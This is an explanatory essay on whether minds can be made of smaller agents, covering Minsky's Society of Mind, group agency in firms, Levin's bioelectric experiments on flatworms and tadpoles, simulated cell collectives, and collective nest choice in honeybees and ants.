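# Nested minds: when smaller agents make up a larger one

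## What does it mean to say that minds are nested?

The claim that minds are nested means that one mind can have other minds among its parts. Biologists have made this claim about bodies and their cells, philosophers have made a related one about companies and courts, and some AI researchers are now looking for a theory that would cover both. Some versions of the claim are stronger than others. Writers also use its key words, especially "agent" and "agreement", in several senses, so they can seem to disagree when they are talking about different things.

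A white blood cell in a woman's hand is part of her, and she is part of the bread company she works for. The cell moves towards bacteria and changes course when they do. The woman wants some tea, believes there is some in the kitchen, and goes to get it. The company raises its prices when flour gets more expensive. Which of these three are agents?

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) says that an agent has states that represent how things are and states that represent how it would like them to be, and that it can act on its surroundings on the basis of both. A person fetching tea, to use his example, clearly meets these conditions. List argues that companies can meet them too. Economists use the same rational-actor models to explain the behaviour of firms and individuals, and he suggests that a profit-maximising firm may fit the model of a self-interested maximiser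 better than any human does.

The cell is a harder case. *Cognition all the way down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) borrows a definition of cognition broad enough to include it. On this definition, cognition is any information processing that lets an organism learn about its surroundings, evaluate them and deal with them so as to survive, grow and reproduce. *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) describes a more demanding view, on which agency belongs to living systems whose parts work together so closely that the whole controls itself and can act independently of its surroundings. The woman meets that standard, but the company probably doesn't, because it is not alive. The cell is doubtful, because so much of what it does is a response to the tissue around it.

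The biologist Michael Levin thinks we should not look for a yes-or-no answer. His *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) arranges systems by what it takes to change their behaviour. Changing a clock's behaviour requires reworking its mechanism. A thermostat has a setpoint, the state it works to restore, and changing the setpoint is enough to change what it does. Animals respond to reward and punishment, and human beings sometimes respond to an argument. Experiments determine where a system belongs on this scale, and the best placement is the one that gives the most prediction and control for the least effort. A company responds to fines and lawyers' letters, which would place it partway along the scale. But a sceptic can reply that the letters persuade the directors and that the company adds nothing, and Levin's scale does not by itself settle the disagreement.

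### The basic terms

An *agent* is a system that pursues goals by changing what it does when circumstances change. A dog that finds the gate shut and goes around by the hedge is an agent, unlike a ball rolling downhill. Pettit, who has worked with List on group agency, gives the example of a robot. To reach its goal in different situations, the robot has to register what is particular to each one and adjust its actions accordingly.

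A *subagent* is an agent that is part of a larger agent, such as the bread company's sales department, which has its own targets and changes its tactics to meet them. A *composite agent* is an agent whose parts are agents. The company is an example, and so is the woman if her cells are agents. *Group agent* is a narrower term for a collective that has goals and beliefs of its own and acts on them, as an appeal court does when it gives a ruling.

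*Collective intelligence* is a group's ability to solve problems, as distinct from the abilities of its individual members. A pub quiz team has it when the team gets answers that no member would have got alone. The team need not have any goals beyond those of its members, so a group can have collective intelligence without being a group agent. An *agreement* is an arrangement in which each part does at least as well by staying as by leaving, whether or not any part understands the arrangement. Neighbours who share a car to work have an agreement in this sense as long as sharing saves each of them money or trouble.

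### Where the idea comes from

The best-known modern version is the "Society of Mind" of Marvin Minsky, a computer scientist at MIT, who began developing it with his colleague Seymour Papert in the early 1970s. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) traces the theory to a robot that their group built to copy structures of children's blocks. No single method worked well by itself. The robot could rarely make out a block's shape by vision alone, and needed knowledge of which objects it was likely to meet. In *Prologue*, the opening chapter of *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky proposed that a mind consists of many small processes, each mindless by itself, which he called agents. When someone lifts a cup of tea, one set of agents keeps hold of the cup, another keeps it level, another moves it to the lips, and none is involved in the others' work. *The World of Blocks*, a later part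 of the book, describes a process called Builder that makes towers by calling on simpler processes such as Find and Get. Builder would seem to know how to build if watched from outside, but it contains only switches that turn one another on and off. Minsky called Builder an "agency" when seen from outside and an "agent" when seen as a piece of machinery, and he located the know-how in the way the parts connect. Singh found that few people had tried to implement much of the theory by 2003.

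Levin applied the idea to cells. He holds that every known mind is a collective, and that the parts of living things are themselves agents in important ways. He calls a body in which every level solves its own problems a multiscale competency architecture. Among AI researchers, Jan Kulveit and Richard Ngo have looked for a scale-free theory, one that uses the same concepts and mathematics at every level. Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* requires the objects at each level to be of the same type. A formalism in which agents vote and the result is a contract doesn't meet this requirement, because a contract is not an agent and cannot vote at the next level. Kulveit compares the subject to strategy before game theory, when generals and gamblers each knew a good deal about conflict but had no common mathematics for it. Ngo's proposal treats an agent as a coalition of competing and cooperating subagents.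 The theory is unfinished. In describing the projects he supervises at MATS, a mentoring programme for researchers, Ngo writes that existing frameworks still do poorly at describing agents that merge with, threaten or model one another.

### Four claims that people run together

A person who says that minds are nested may mean any of four things:

- things have parts;
- the parts have competence of their own;
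- the whole has goals that no part has;
- the whole has experiences.

McMillen and Levin (2024), in *Collective intelligence*, distinguish nesting in structure from nesting in function. A brick wall is nested only in structure, because it has parts but no brick can do anything. In a system nested in function, each level solves problems in its own domain. McMillen and Levin claim that living things are nested in function as well as in structure.

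A group of competent agents does not necessarily have goals of its own. List points out that although the pedestrians on a street are all capable people, treating them as a single agent would not help explain anything. He says the same of some groups that cooperate. When workers strike, or villagers jointly provide something the whole village can use, he holds that the agents are still the individuals, even though they act together and benefit from it.

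McMillen and Levin's example of goals that belong to the whole is a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. Some of its cells dealt with the lever and others received the nutrients, but no cell had both experiences within the time that mattered. So the rat has learned a link between lever and food that none of its cells could have learned. Another of their examples is the keratocyte, a kind of skin cell. In an electric field, a whole keratocyte migrates towards the cathode, while keratocyte fragments migrate towards the anode. This shows that we can't predict what the whole will do by assuming that it does what its pieces do. But it is weaker evidence, at least for goals, because a thing can drift in an electric field without having a goal.

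McMillen and Levin, List, and Kulveit all base the claim about goals on the usefulness of a description. McMillen and Levin judge a description by whether it improves prediction and control and leads to new discoveries. If someone objects that the rat's memory is only a pattern in its cells, fully explained by chemistry, they reply that chemistry also underlies everything a human being does. List argues similarly that if social scientists cannot explain what firms do without treating them as agents, that is a provisional reason to think that firms are agents. Kulveit follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in asking whether it is useful to model the collective as an agent. He looks for systems in which this is useful at two levels at once, which includes a corporation but not a crowd in a shopping mall. Readers who think that a description can be useful without being literally true will need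 a further argument.

The definitions also allow a whole to have goals without having experiences. List's three conditions do not mention feeling, and McMillen and Levin explicitly make no claim about first-person experience in unfamiliar collectives. Writing alone, Levin regards sentience as tied to goal-directed activity, so on his view having goals and having experiences may be more closely linked than the definitions suggest. Whether one conscious being can have another as a part is a separate dispute.

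A whole can have a goal even if its parts have no competence at all, so the four claims do not each depend on the one before. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at its setpoint without any clever components. Minsky thought that a theory of mind had to explain intelligence using parts that are not themselves intelligent. If any of the small processes were intelligent, he argued, the theory would resemble the nineteenth-century chess-playing machine that had a person hidden inside. So whenever one of his agents had to do something complicated, he replaced it with a society of simpler ones. Most of Minsky's agents are therefore not agents in the sense of systems that pursue goals flexibly. Singh compares them to subroutines and warns against picturing them as a human community, because they are narrow specialists, unlike people. Minsky himself sometimes drew on human organisations, as in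 *Hierarchies*, where he likens Builder to an executive far removed from the subordinates who do the work.

Minsky and Levin both describe minds as collectives, but they disagree about the parts. Minsky worried about circularity, since a theory that explains a mind by smaller minds has not explained anything. *Notes on Compositional Agency*, an unsigned set of working notes, suggests how Levin's view might avoid this problem. It interprets Levin as saying that if we could score systems for agency, a system that scores *x* would consist of parts that score *x* − *ε*, where *ε* is fairly small. He would not be claiming that every agent literally consists of agents in one fixed sense of the word. The explanation then makes progress at each step down, because the parts are always somewhat simpler than the whole. But only a handful of levels separate a molecule from a person, so if molecules score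 close to zero and people score high, at least one step has to be large. At that step, Minsky's question of how intelligence comes from parts that have little or none still has to be answered.

Ngo has suggested a stricter test for subagents, according to the same notes. A part counts only if it has situational awareness, meaning that it responds strategically to its own place in the wider world. The sales department would pass this test, but Minsky's Grasp would not, and the white blood cell probably wouldn't either. Under this test, companies are nested minds, but bodies may well not be.

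### Three senses of agreement

If larger agents do arise from smaller ones, something has to hold the parts together. Agreement among them is a natural candidate, but "agreement" can mean at least three different things.

One is an explicit bargain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives Thomas Hobbes's account of government as the classic case, in which people leave the state of nature by making a contract. The bread company rests partly on its contracts with staff and suppliers. Cells cannot have made any such bargain. Even among people, not every arrangement can begin with a bargain, because bargaining requires a language. Bertrand Russell mocked the idea that "hitherto speechless elders" once met and agreed on what to call a cow.

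Agreement can also be an arrangement that happens to suit every part. John Locke spoke of tacit agreement, where nobody has agreed to anything but matters stand as if they had, though it is hard to say in what respect they do. David Hume gave a better account with his example of two men in a rowing boat. The boat moves only if they pull together, and they do so without promising each other anything, because each gains by keeping time as long as the other does. Hume still required each man to see that the interest was common. Without that requirement, we are left with the definition given earlier, which requires only that no part would do better by leaving and so could in principle apply to a cell.

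In the loosest sense, minds are nested when the smaller ones coordinate through shared signals. Soldiers march in step to a drum, and a conscript can keep step while wishing he were at home. McMillen and Levin say that biologists count a sheet of thousands of cells as one embryo because the cells line up with one another and all work towards a single anatomy. This shows that the cells coordinate, but not whether any particular cell is better off for it.

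In Minsky's picture of the mind, there is plenty of coordination among the parts but little else, and none of them has consented to the arrangement. In a report to the US Office of Naval Research, *ONR Final Report 1988*, he argued that cooperation matters less inside a mind than what he called "exploitative" activity. The specialised parts use different internal languages and cannot understand one another, so each learns to use some of the others for their effects without knowing how they produce them. Other parts have to keep the specialists from conflicting over limited resources, and these managers work only from summaries.

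Whether agreement produces larger agents therefore depends on what "agreement" means. If it means an explicit bargain, the answer is no for bodies and brains and partly yes for companies. If it means coordination, the answer is close to a trivial yes, since hardly anyone would regard parts that did not coordinate at all as a single agent. But coordination is not enough, because strikers coordinate too. The question is substantive only if agreement means an arrangement that suits every part. Such an arrangement is not sufficient by List's standard either, since his villagers all gain from cooperating but do not form a group agent. A group agent also does not need agreement in the everyday sense of shared opinion, since List allows that its members may be in deep conflict about what the group should do.

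Larger agents may still need an arrangement that suits every part, even if they need other things as well. Testing this requires saying what it means for a part to do better or worse. That is fairly easy for the woman at the bread company, because she earns a wage and could work elsewhere. It is much less clear for a cell. McMillen and Levin describe cancer as what happens when cells become disconnected from the signals of the surrounding tissue and go back to behaving like single-celled organisms. This is about as close as a cell comes to leaving, but whether the cell has done well depends on whether one counts its survival, its descendants or something else. The question has no meaning for a process like Minsky's Grasp, which has nothing to gain or lose.

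## How do cells with goals of their own build one body?

Every human body begins as a single cell, and the cells that descend from it build hands, eyes and a brain with none of them in charge. Levin's explanation starts with what each cell can do alone, such as keeping its internal acidity within the narrow range it needs. The cell senses the acidity and, when the value drifts from the setpoint, changes its chemistry until the value returns. Levin (2023), in *Bioelectric networks*, treats such feedback loops as the simplest goals in a body. His multiscale competency architecture describes how many of these loops, once connected, correct errors that no single cell could detect.

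### From one cell's setpoint to the shape of a limb

Animal cells descend from free-living single-celled organisms, which had to feed and protect themselves on their own. Levin (2023), in *Darwin's agential materials*, infers that evolution built animals from cells that could already do a good deal. But these cells had no way to act on information about anything beyond their own surroundings.

Of the ways cells connect, Levin has studied electricity most. Channels and pumps in a cell's membrane keep different amounts of potassium, sodium, chloride and hydrogen ions on each side, which produces a voltage across the membrane. Nerve cells signal by changing this voltage, but other cells also have these channels and pumps, and bodies relied on them before nerves evolved. Neighbouring cells can share their voltage through gap junctions, which are channels that connect the insides of two cells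 directly and let current and small molecules through. Voltage opens and closes many of these channels, and the channels also change the voltage. As a result, a sheet of connected cells can settle into a stable pattern of higher and lower voltage that no cell could maintain alone.

According to Levin, connecting cells enlarges every part of the feedback loop. An isolated cell can measure only its own state and whatever touches it, while a connected group can measure a difference between its two ends, maintain a target for that difference, and move or multiply cells to return to it.

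Stress may connect cells in a similar way. Levin defines stress as the effect on a system of being far from its goal, and he suggests that an agent's abilities grow when its sensors begin to respond to the stress of others. Suppose a cell in the wrong place releases a chemical that disturbs its neighbours. Each neighbour acts only to reduce its own disturbance, but they will keep shifting until the misplaced cell has moved and the chemical has gone. This is a hypothesis about how goals could grow, and there is less evidence for it than for gap junctions.

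At the next level up, the tissue corrects its shape. A salamander that loses part of a leg regrows what is missing, wherever the cut was, and the growth stops when the leg is complete. McMillen and Levin describe an experiment in which a tail grafted onto an amphibian's flank slowly turned into a limb, and the cells at its tip became toes. Nothing was wrong in those cells' immediate surroundings, since they were tail-tip cells at the tip of a tail. They were out of place only in relation to the whole body, so the information that changed them must have come from well beyond them. However, a signal spreading from the flank could have carried that information, and the experiment doesn't show that the body holds a plan of a limb anywhere.

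Signals among cells also determine how many larger agents there are. An early bird embryo is a flat sheet of cells that normally becomes one animal. If an experimenter scratches the sheet, the cells on either side cannot detect each other until the scratch heals, and each island of cells may start an embryo of its own. McMillen and Levin show a pair of conjoined duck twins as an example. The number of embryos depends on which cells can communicate while the embryo is forming, so the cells' genes do not fix it in advance.

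The larger system also influences its parts. When the woman at the bread company reaches for her tea, her decision ultimately changes the voltage in muscle cells, which have no information about tea and simply follow their own chemistry. Levin says that the larger system "deforms the option space" of its parts, meaning that it changes their conditions so that what they do anyway serves a higher-level goal. Similarly, a manager can draw her staff to the meeting room by moving the biscuits there.

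### The cognitive light cone

Levin compares agents of very different kinds by the size of their goals. An agent's *cognitive light cone* is the extent, in space and time, of the largest goal it can pursue. The name comes from physics, where an event's light cone contains everything that the event could affect or that could have affected it.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar compares the concentration around it now with the concentration a few seconds ago, and keeps going if it has risen. Its goal concerns the water around a body a few thousandths of a millimetre long, over seconds or minutes, so its cone is tiny. The tissue that regrows a salamander's leg works towards a state centimetres across and weeks away. A person can try to slow global warming, and Levin points out that human goals of that size may have endpoints long after the person's death. That person also contains cells regulating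 their acidity and tissues repairing their shape, so one body has cones of all these sizes at once.

The cone measures the size of a system's goals, not how far it can sense or act. An astronomer can see a galaxy without aiming to change it. A wide cone also doesn't imply much intelligence. An automatic sluice that keeps a long reservoir at a fixed level has a goal far larger in space than any a mouse pursues, but the mouse is much more intelligent. To measure the cone, we first have to decide what the system's goals are. For a regrowing leg this is fairly easy, because experimenters can cut the leg in different places and see what the tissue restores.

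### Flatworms that store a second head

The best evidence that a tissue can store a target shape comes from planarians, flatworms that regrow a whole body from a fragment. The middle piece of a worm normally grows a head at the front and a tail at the back. Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017), in *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, tested whether this depends on the electrical connections among cells. They cut the heads and tails off *Dugesia japonica* worms and, within half an hour, put the middle pieces into octanol, which blocks the gap junctions that form these connections. After two to three days they moved the pieces to plain water, and three weeks after the cut they counted heads. Of 593 worms, 72% looked normal, 25% had a head at each end, and about 3% had no eyes.

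The researchers then cut the worms again in plain water, long after the octanol had washed out of the tissue. All 100 of the two-headed worms grew two heads again. They kept doing so over months of further cuts, until they were too small to cut.

When the researchers recut 155 of the worms that looked normal after treatment with octanol, 23% grew two heads, nearly the same proportion as in the first round. This was surprising because octanol seemed to have missed these worms, as drugs often miss some of the animals in an experiment. Durant and colleagues found nothing unusual in the worms' tissue structure, the distribution of their stem cells or the activity of the main genes that mark front and back, but the pattern of voltage along the body had changed. The researchers could get two-headed worms to regrow the normal one-headed body by altering their voltage with a drug that blocks an ion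 pump. All the worms came from a single clone, so inherited differences can't explain why some grew one head and some grew two.

A worm's present anatomy can therefore differ from the anatomy it will rebuild. Octanol's effect is similar to changing a thermostat's setpoint, but a thermostat that someone turns up starts heating at once, whereas a one-headed worm with the altered pattern remains one-headed until someone cuts it. The pattern works more like an instruction for the next repair than a state that the body constantly defends. Chis-Ciure and Levin similarly describe it as a stored guide to how many heads to grow after an injury.

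Durant and colleagues point out that blocking the genes for three gap-junction proteins also produces two-headed worms, which makes an unrelated side effect of octanol a less likely explanation. But voltage is one influence among several. In 1898 the biologist T. H. Morgan reported that very narrow slices of flatworm often grew heads at both ends without any drug, and chemical gradients along the body also affect which end grows a head. The review *Physiological controls of large-scale patterning in planarian regeneration* adds that drugs acting on serotonin, dopamine or acetylcholine can produce headless worms as well as two-headed ones. Two heads may be a common way for flatworm regeneration to go wrong, but that doesn't explain as easily why the change persisted or why it was present in worms that looked normal. The voltage measurements covered only the outermost layers of cells, because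 the researchers couldn't see the dye any deeper.

Blocking communication between cells can change the kind of head a flatworm regrows, as well as the number. In *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies*, experimenters beheaded *Girardia dorotocephala* flatworms and briefly gave them octanol to block this communication. Some grew heads shaped like those of three other species. The shape of the brain and the distribution of stem cells changed too, even though the worms' genes stayed the same.

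### Tadpoles, xenobots and tumours

A tadpole's face has to change shape to become a frog's. McMillen and Levin report that tadpoles with their organs in the wrong places still become normal frogs, because the organs take unusual routes that bring the face closer to a normal frog's. They regard this as an ideal example of intelligence as the nineteenth-century psychologist William James defined it, reaching the same goal by different means. The result rules out a fixed sequence of movements, because if each organ moved a set distance in a set direction, the frog's organs would be in the wrong places too. Knowing how far experimenters can displace the organs before the repair fails would be even more informative, because it would show how large an error the tissue can correct.

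Levin describes other tadpoles that grew with no eyes in the usual place and one eye on the tail. That eye could connect to the spinal cord, and the tadpoles learned to respond to coloured light in an automated training apparatus. Tadpoles had not evolved to see with their tails, so the nervous system must have been flexible enough to use signals from an eye in a new place.

Xenobots are tiny living clumps that researchers make from the cells of frog embryos, some of them from skin cells alone. The skin cells stick together and grow cilia, small beating hairs that drive the clump through water. On a tadpole, the same hairs move mucus across the skin. Researchers don't have to alter the cells' genes, so the cells can evidently form a kind of body that evolution never selected them to form. But swimming is weak evidence that the clump has a goal, because the beating hairs would move it whether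 or not it had one.

Levin sees cancer as a return to single-celled life, which fits the idea of the light cone. A healthy liver cell contributes to a goal the size of a liver, while a cancerous one has only goals the size of a cell, and the rest of the body becomes part of its surroundings. If this is right, signals from healthy tissue should sometimes be able to return a tumour cell to normal behaviour without repairing its genes. McMillen and Levin cite experiments in which chemical cues from a cell's surroundings did so, and say that more recent work has turned to electrical cues. These results fit Levin's account, but they would also fit a simpler one, in which healthy tissue restrains growth, that doesn't require cells to have goals.

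### Simulated cells that build a flag

If body cells are so capable, genes don't have to specify where every cell goes. In *Darwin's agential materials*, Levin argues that evolution can instead change the signals that steer cells, much as a trainer changes an animal's behaviour without rewiring its brain. He adds that evolution itself doesn't need a goal to do this. One of his examples shows how indirectly genes determine anatomy. Young axolotls have legs but tadpoles don't, and nobody could predict from the two genomes whether an embryo made of half frog and half axolotl cells would have legs as a young animal.

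Biologists can't compare real animals made of capable cells with ones made of passive cells, because the passive kind doesn't exist, but they can compare the two in a computer simulation. In *Evolutionary Implications of Self-Assembling Cybernetic Materials with Collective Problem-Solving Intelligence*, Hartl, Risi and Levin (2024) simulated an eight-by-eight grid of cells and used an evolutionary algorithm to find settings that would make the cells form the Czech flag.

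Each cell stores four numbers. The largest of the first three sets the cell's colour (blue, white or red), and the fourth can act as a signal. At every step, a small neural network in the cell extracts information from the cell's own numbers and those of its eight neighbours, averages it, and adjusts the cell's numbers. The averaging removes any record of which neighbour a signal came from, and even mixes the neighbours' states with the cell's own. After 25 steps, the program scores the grid as a whole, not each cell, adding a point for each correct colour and subtracting one for each wrong colour, with small adjustments for holding the finished flag and for getting stuck.

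The simulated genome had one part for the cells' starting numbers and another for the settings of their networks, which were identical in every cell. Hartl and colleagues ran evolution with the networks working and then with them switched off, so the starting numbers had to specify the flag directly. Random noise disturbed the cells in both cases. In two runs the researchers chose as representative, evolution reached a correct flag after 428 generations with working networks and after 668 without them. The starting numbers that evolved alongside working networks gave a poor flag by themselves, so the cells produced much of the pattern.

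In a larger set of runs, the researchers varied the noise and the probability that a cell would carry out the change its network proposed. Without noise, specifying the flag directly was fastest because there was nothing to correct. At the two highest noise levels, direct specification never succeeded within 2,000 generations, while evolution with active cells could still find solutions. At the higher noise levels, evolution was fastest when cells carried out about half of the proposed changes rather than all of them. Hartl and colleagues suspect this is because the networks start out random, so cells that always act on them ruin good starting patterns.

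The simulation partly supports Levin's view of evolution. Capable parts made evolution faster when conditions were unreliable and slower when they were reliable. Conditions in real bodies are unreliable, so the runs with unreliable conditions are probably the better guide to how animals evolve. But the simulation evolved towards a pattern of 64 squares that the researchers had chosen in advance, and animal evolution has no preset target.

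Whether simulated cells maintain a pattern after building it depends on what evolution rewarded. In *Aging as a Loss of Goal-Directedness*, Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin (2025) evolved cells to build a pattern but not to repair it. The cells completed the pattern and then gradually lost it, even without noise or programmed decay in the simulation. Pio-Lopez and colleagues propose that animals age for a similar reason, because cells that have finished building the adult body no longer have a common target. That is a bold claim to base on a simulation. The result does show that a group of cells can build a shape without being able to maintain it, which means the shape is not a setpoint for the group.

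### Is this cognition?

Feedback towards a setpoint is common, and most of it involves no thought. A toilet cistern refills to the same level after every flush. In a 2018 paper on what he called the "cognition wars", the philosopher Fred Adams objected to claims that cells learn, remember and decide. According to Chis-Ciure and Levin, he thinks these claims stretch the meaning of those words. Adams holds that cognition in the full sense requires representations that are about something, present it in one way rather than another, and can be wrong. For example, a woman may want to meet the new mayor but not the man who dented her car, even if they are the same man, because she represents him in two ways.

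Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that tissues have basic versions of these features. The flatworm's voltage pattern is about a number of heads, which can differ from the number the worm has now. Tissues also misread such patterns and build abnormal bodies. This answers only part of the objection. A two-head pattern in a one-headed worm is about something that isn't there yet, but that doesn't make it false, just as an empty fridge doesn't make a shopping list false. And nothing in the experiments suggests that a worm represents the same anatomy in two different ways.

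They also propose a measurement that could move the argument away from the meaning of words. It compares the cost of reaching a goal by blind search with the cost that the system actually pays:

*K* = log₁₀(cost of blind search ÷ actual cost)

A system that does no better than chance has a *K* of 0, and each additional point means it searches ten times more efficiently. For a fair comparison, the blind searcher must have the same possible moves as the real system, use the same resources for each move, and obey the same physical limits.

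One of their cases is the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, which follows a chemical to food 100 micrometres away, or about ten cell lengths. To estimate how long a randomly wandering amoeba would take, they square the distance and divide by a measured rate of random movement, 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute, which gives 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They say a real amoeba takes about 100 seconds, which makes it 150 to 200 times more efficient, with a *K* of about 2.2. This *K* may be too high. By their own figures, the amoeba pushes out a projection about 3 micrometres long every 15 seconds. If each projection moves it forward by that length, the journey takes about 500 seconds and *K* falls to about 1.5.

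In their other case, *K* is far higher and depends even more on assumptions. Barium destroys a flatworm's head within days, but a worm kept in barium grows a new head that tolerates it by day 37. About 2,700 genes change their activity in the tolerant heads. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires the right combination of ten of them. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ such combinations, and 100,000 stem cells, each trying a new one every 30 hours, would need about 10²⁰ years to try them all. That makes *K* about 21. The calculation assumes that blind search has to try every combination. If a million combinations would work equally well, blind search would be about a million times quicker, and *K* would drop to 15. If each gene has its own feedback loop, the worm doesn't have to search through combinations.

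A high *K* also doesn't distinguish thinking from ordinary physics. A marble released inside a bowl reaches the bottom much sooner than one wandering at random would. If we say that gravity rules out wandering uphill, so the marble has no advantage in a fair comparison, we need to explain why chemistry doesn't rule out the amoeba's wrong turns in the same way. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that *K* isn't the same as cognition in Adams's sense, and present it as a measure of intelligence that researchers can calculate and argue about.

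Part of the dispute is about facts. The slime mould *Physarum*, a single giant cell, gradually becomes willing to cross an unpleasant chemical to reach a reward, and Levin counts this as learning. But a 2021 review by Loy and colleagues found that the evidence for associative learning (in which one event comes to signal another) in single-celled organisms was limited and that some of it had not replicated. Chis-Ciure and Levin agree that the experiments are difficult but remain optimistic.

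Levin mainly answers the sceptics with his usual test of prediction and control. He sees no sharp line between knowing something and "knowing" it in quotation marks, only a difference in how useful the word is. The flatworm experiment is good evidence for describing a tissue as having a stored target. Someone who looked only at visible anatomy would have had little reason to recut worms that seemed normal. But Durant and colleagues also describe the voltage pattern as a switch with more than one stable position, and that description gives the same predictions without mentioning thought. So far, the evidence favours describing the process as feedback towards a setpoint rather than as a fixed sequence of chemical steps, but it is less clear what the language of cognition adds. Levin can answer that psychological ideas suggest experiments nobody would otherwise try, though a good metaphor can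 do that too.

Adams's objection doesn't rule out a tissue being an agent, because the definition of an agent doesn't require thought. The tissue of a scrambled tadpole face meets that definition by taking new routes to the same result.

### Do the cells agree to any of it?

Chis-Ciure and Levin sometimes write as if cells agree on what a signal means. They point out that a voltage pattern contains none of the forces needed to build a head, and leads to one only because the cells respond to it in a particular way. They compare it to a sign whose meanings are "mutually agreed-upon". Cells can't have made an explicit agreement, so this has to mean something weaker, perhaps a convention like the one between Hume's rowers, who each keep time because the other does and could stop. But cells in one body respond alike simply because they inherited the same machinery from the same egg, which doesn't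 require any agreement between them.

If agreement means only coordination through shared signals, the experiments show many examples of it. Blocking gap junctions for two or three days can permanently change the number of heads, and a scratch can turn one embryo into two.

It is hard to say whether an arrangement suits every cell, because it is unclear what counts as doing well for a cell. In the hand of a human embryo, the cells between the developing fingers die and the fingers separate. Those cells don't survive, but the body they helped to shape carries the same genes. The experiments described here measured what cells built, not whether any cell gained by building it.

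The simulated flag shows that such an arrangement isn't always necessary. Hartl's cells have no scores of their own and cannot leave the grid. They still form a pattern and correct errors in it, because the evolutionary algorithm kept the genomes whose whole grids came closest to a flag. But a real body also needs some way of stopping cells that mutate and multiply at the expense of others. This can't happen in the simulation, where all the cells run the same network.

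## Do groups of animals and people solve problems that their members cannot?

A researcher can give a single ant or person a group's problem to solve alone and compare the result with the group's, but can't test a single cell on regrowing a leg in the same way. *Decision Rules and Group Rationality* distinguishes groups that do better than their average member from groups that do better than their best member. Only groups of the second kind solve problems that no member could. A pub quiz team, for example, can easily beat its average member and still score lower than its most knowledgeable member would alone.

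### How a swarm of bees chooses a home

In spring, several thousand worker bees leave their hive with the queen and cluster nearby. A few hundred of the oldest, the scouts, search for a new home. According to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study* of human teams, most of the bees never visit any site, and most of those that do visit only one. A scout that finds a promising hollow returns and performs a waggle dance, repeated circuits that show other bees the hollow's direction and distance. She dances more intensely for a better site. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the site and may dance for it themselves, so good sites tend to gain supporters faster than poor ones.

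Recruitment alone could leave a swarm stuck between two good sites. Seeley and five colleagues found in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms* (2011) that scouts also interrupt one another. A scout gives a stop signal by butting her head against a dancer and vibrating briefly. One signal usually has no immediate effect, but several make a dancer more likely to quit. The researchers filmed 40 dancers closely, and the 23 that received stop signals quit dancing an average of about 36 seconds after the signals began.

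To find out which scouts were stopping which dancers, the researchers took two swarms, one at a time, to an island with no natural nest holes and offered each a pair of identical boxes. They marked scouts that visited one box with pink paint and scouts that visited the other with yellow. While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the rival box and 24 from scouts of their own.

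The choice ends when the number of scouts supporting one site reaches a threshold called a quorum. Scouts then make a piping sound that prompts the other bees to warm up for flight. After this point, the bias in the island swarms disappeared, with 185 signals from rivals and 210 from supporters of the same box. Seeley and his colleagues think this general silencing brings the scouts back to the cluster in time to leave with the others.

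They did not block the signals to see whether dances would go on longer, so the evidence that the signals stop dances is indirect, though fairly good. The signals came mostly near the ends of dances, even long ones. If signals and endings had both become more likely as time passed, long dances should have received many signals halfway through. In two more swarms, which had only one box to consider, 26% of dancers received stop signals before the decision, compared with 66% when there were two boxes.

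A short calculation shows why it matters that scouts mainly stop their rivals. Let *A* and *B* be the shares of scouts supporting two equally good sites, and *u* the share supporting neither. The model in *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, reduced to this case, is:

d*A*/d*t* = γ*u* + ρ*uA* − α*A* − β*AB*

The terms stand for scouts that find the site unaided, scouts that a dancer recruits, scouts that lose interest, and scouts that rivals stop. The equation for *B* is the same with the letters exchanged. Subtracting one from the other gives:

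d(*A* − *B*)/d*t* = (*A* − *B*)(ρ*u* − α)

A small lead therefore grows only if ρ*u* is larger than α, which requires a large enough pool of uncommitted scouts. Without stop signals, the pool shrinks until any lead fades and the swarm settles into a tie. Stop signals keep returning scouts to the pool, and the site with more dancers recruits more of them. The signals also remove the same number of scouts from each side, which is a larger share of the smaller side. If rivals stop ten scouts on each side, a lead of 60 to 40 becomes 50 to 30.

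Seeley and his colleagues found the same thing in their own models. The swarm stayed tied when scouts converted rivals directly or when they stopped every dancer they met. When scouts stopped only rivals, and did so often enough, the swarm chose at random between two equal sites, and chose the better of two unequal sites if the difference in quality was large enough. The evidence for tie-breaking comes from the models, since the experiment had no swarms without stop signals for comparison.

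### One ant against the colony

*Temnothorax* ants also choose nests together, and they are easier to test alone. A scout slowly leads another ant to a site, waiting longer before recruiting if the site is poor. Once enough ants are leading others to one site, they start carrying nestmates there, which is faster. *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups* adds that colonies usually choose between sites through the number of ants recruited to each, rather than depending on scouts that have seen several.

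Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, used a decoy to compare single ants with whole colonies. These ants like dark nests with small entrances. Suppose one nest is dark but has a wide entrance, and another is bright but has a narrow one. The decoy is a third nest, as dark as the first but with an even wider entrance. It can make the first nest look better by comparison, though it gives an ant no reason to change its mind about the other two. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes the same weakness in honeybees and hummingbirds choosing between sources of nectar.

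Isolated ants changed which of two nests they preferred depending on the decoy they had seen, while colonies kept the same preference with or without a decoy. An earlier experiment with 26 colonies also found no decoy effect. Sasaki and Pratt note that pooling many judgements is known to cancel random errors, but that here the colony avoided an error even though every isolated ant was prone to the same kind.

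A likely reason is that most ants in a colony never see enough nests to make the misleading comparison. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* describes a model in which each ant accepts or rejects the nest in front of her without comparing it with others, and recruits other ants if she accepts it. These rules are enough to reproduce the choices that colonies make. Dividing up the work also helps colonies handle more options. When the options rose from one good and one poor nest to four of each, isolated ants chose much worse, but colonies did as well as before.

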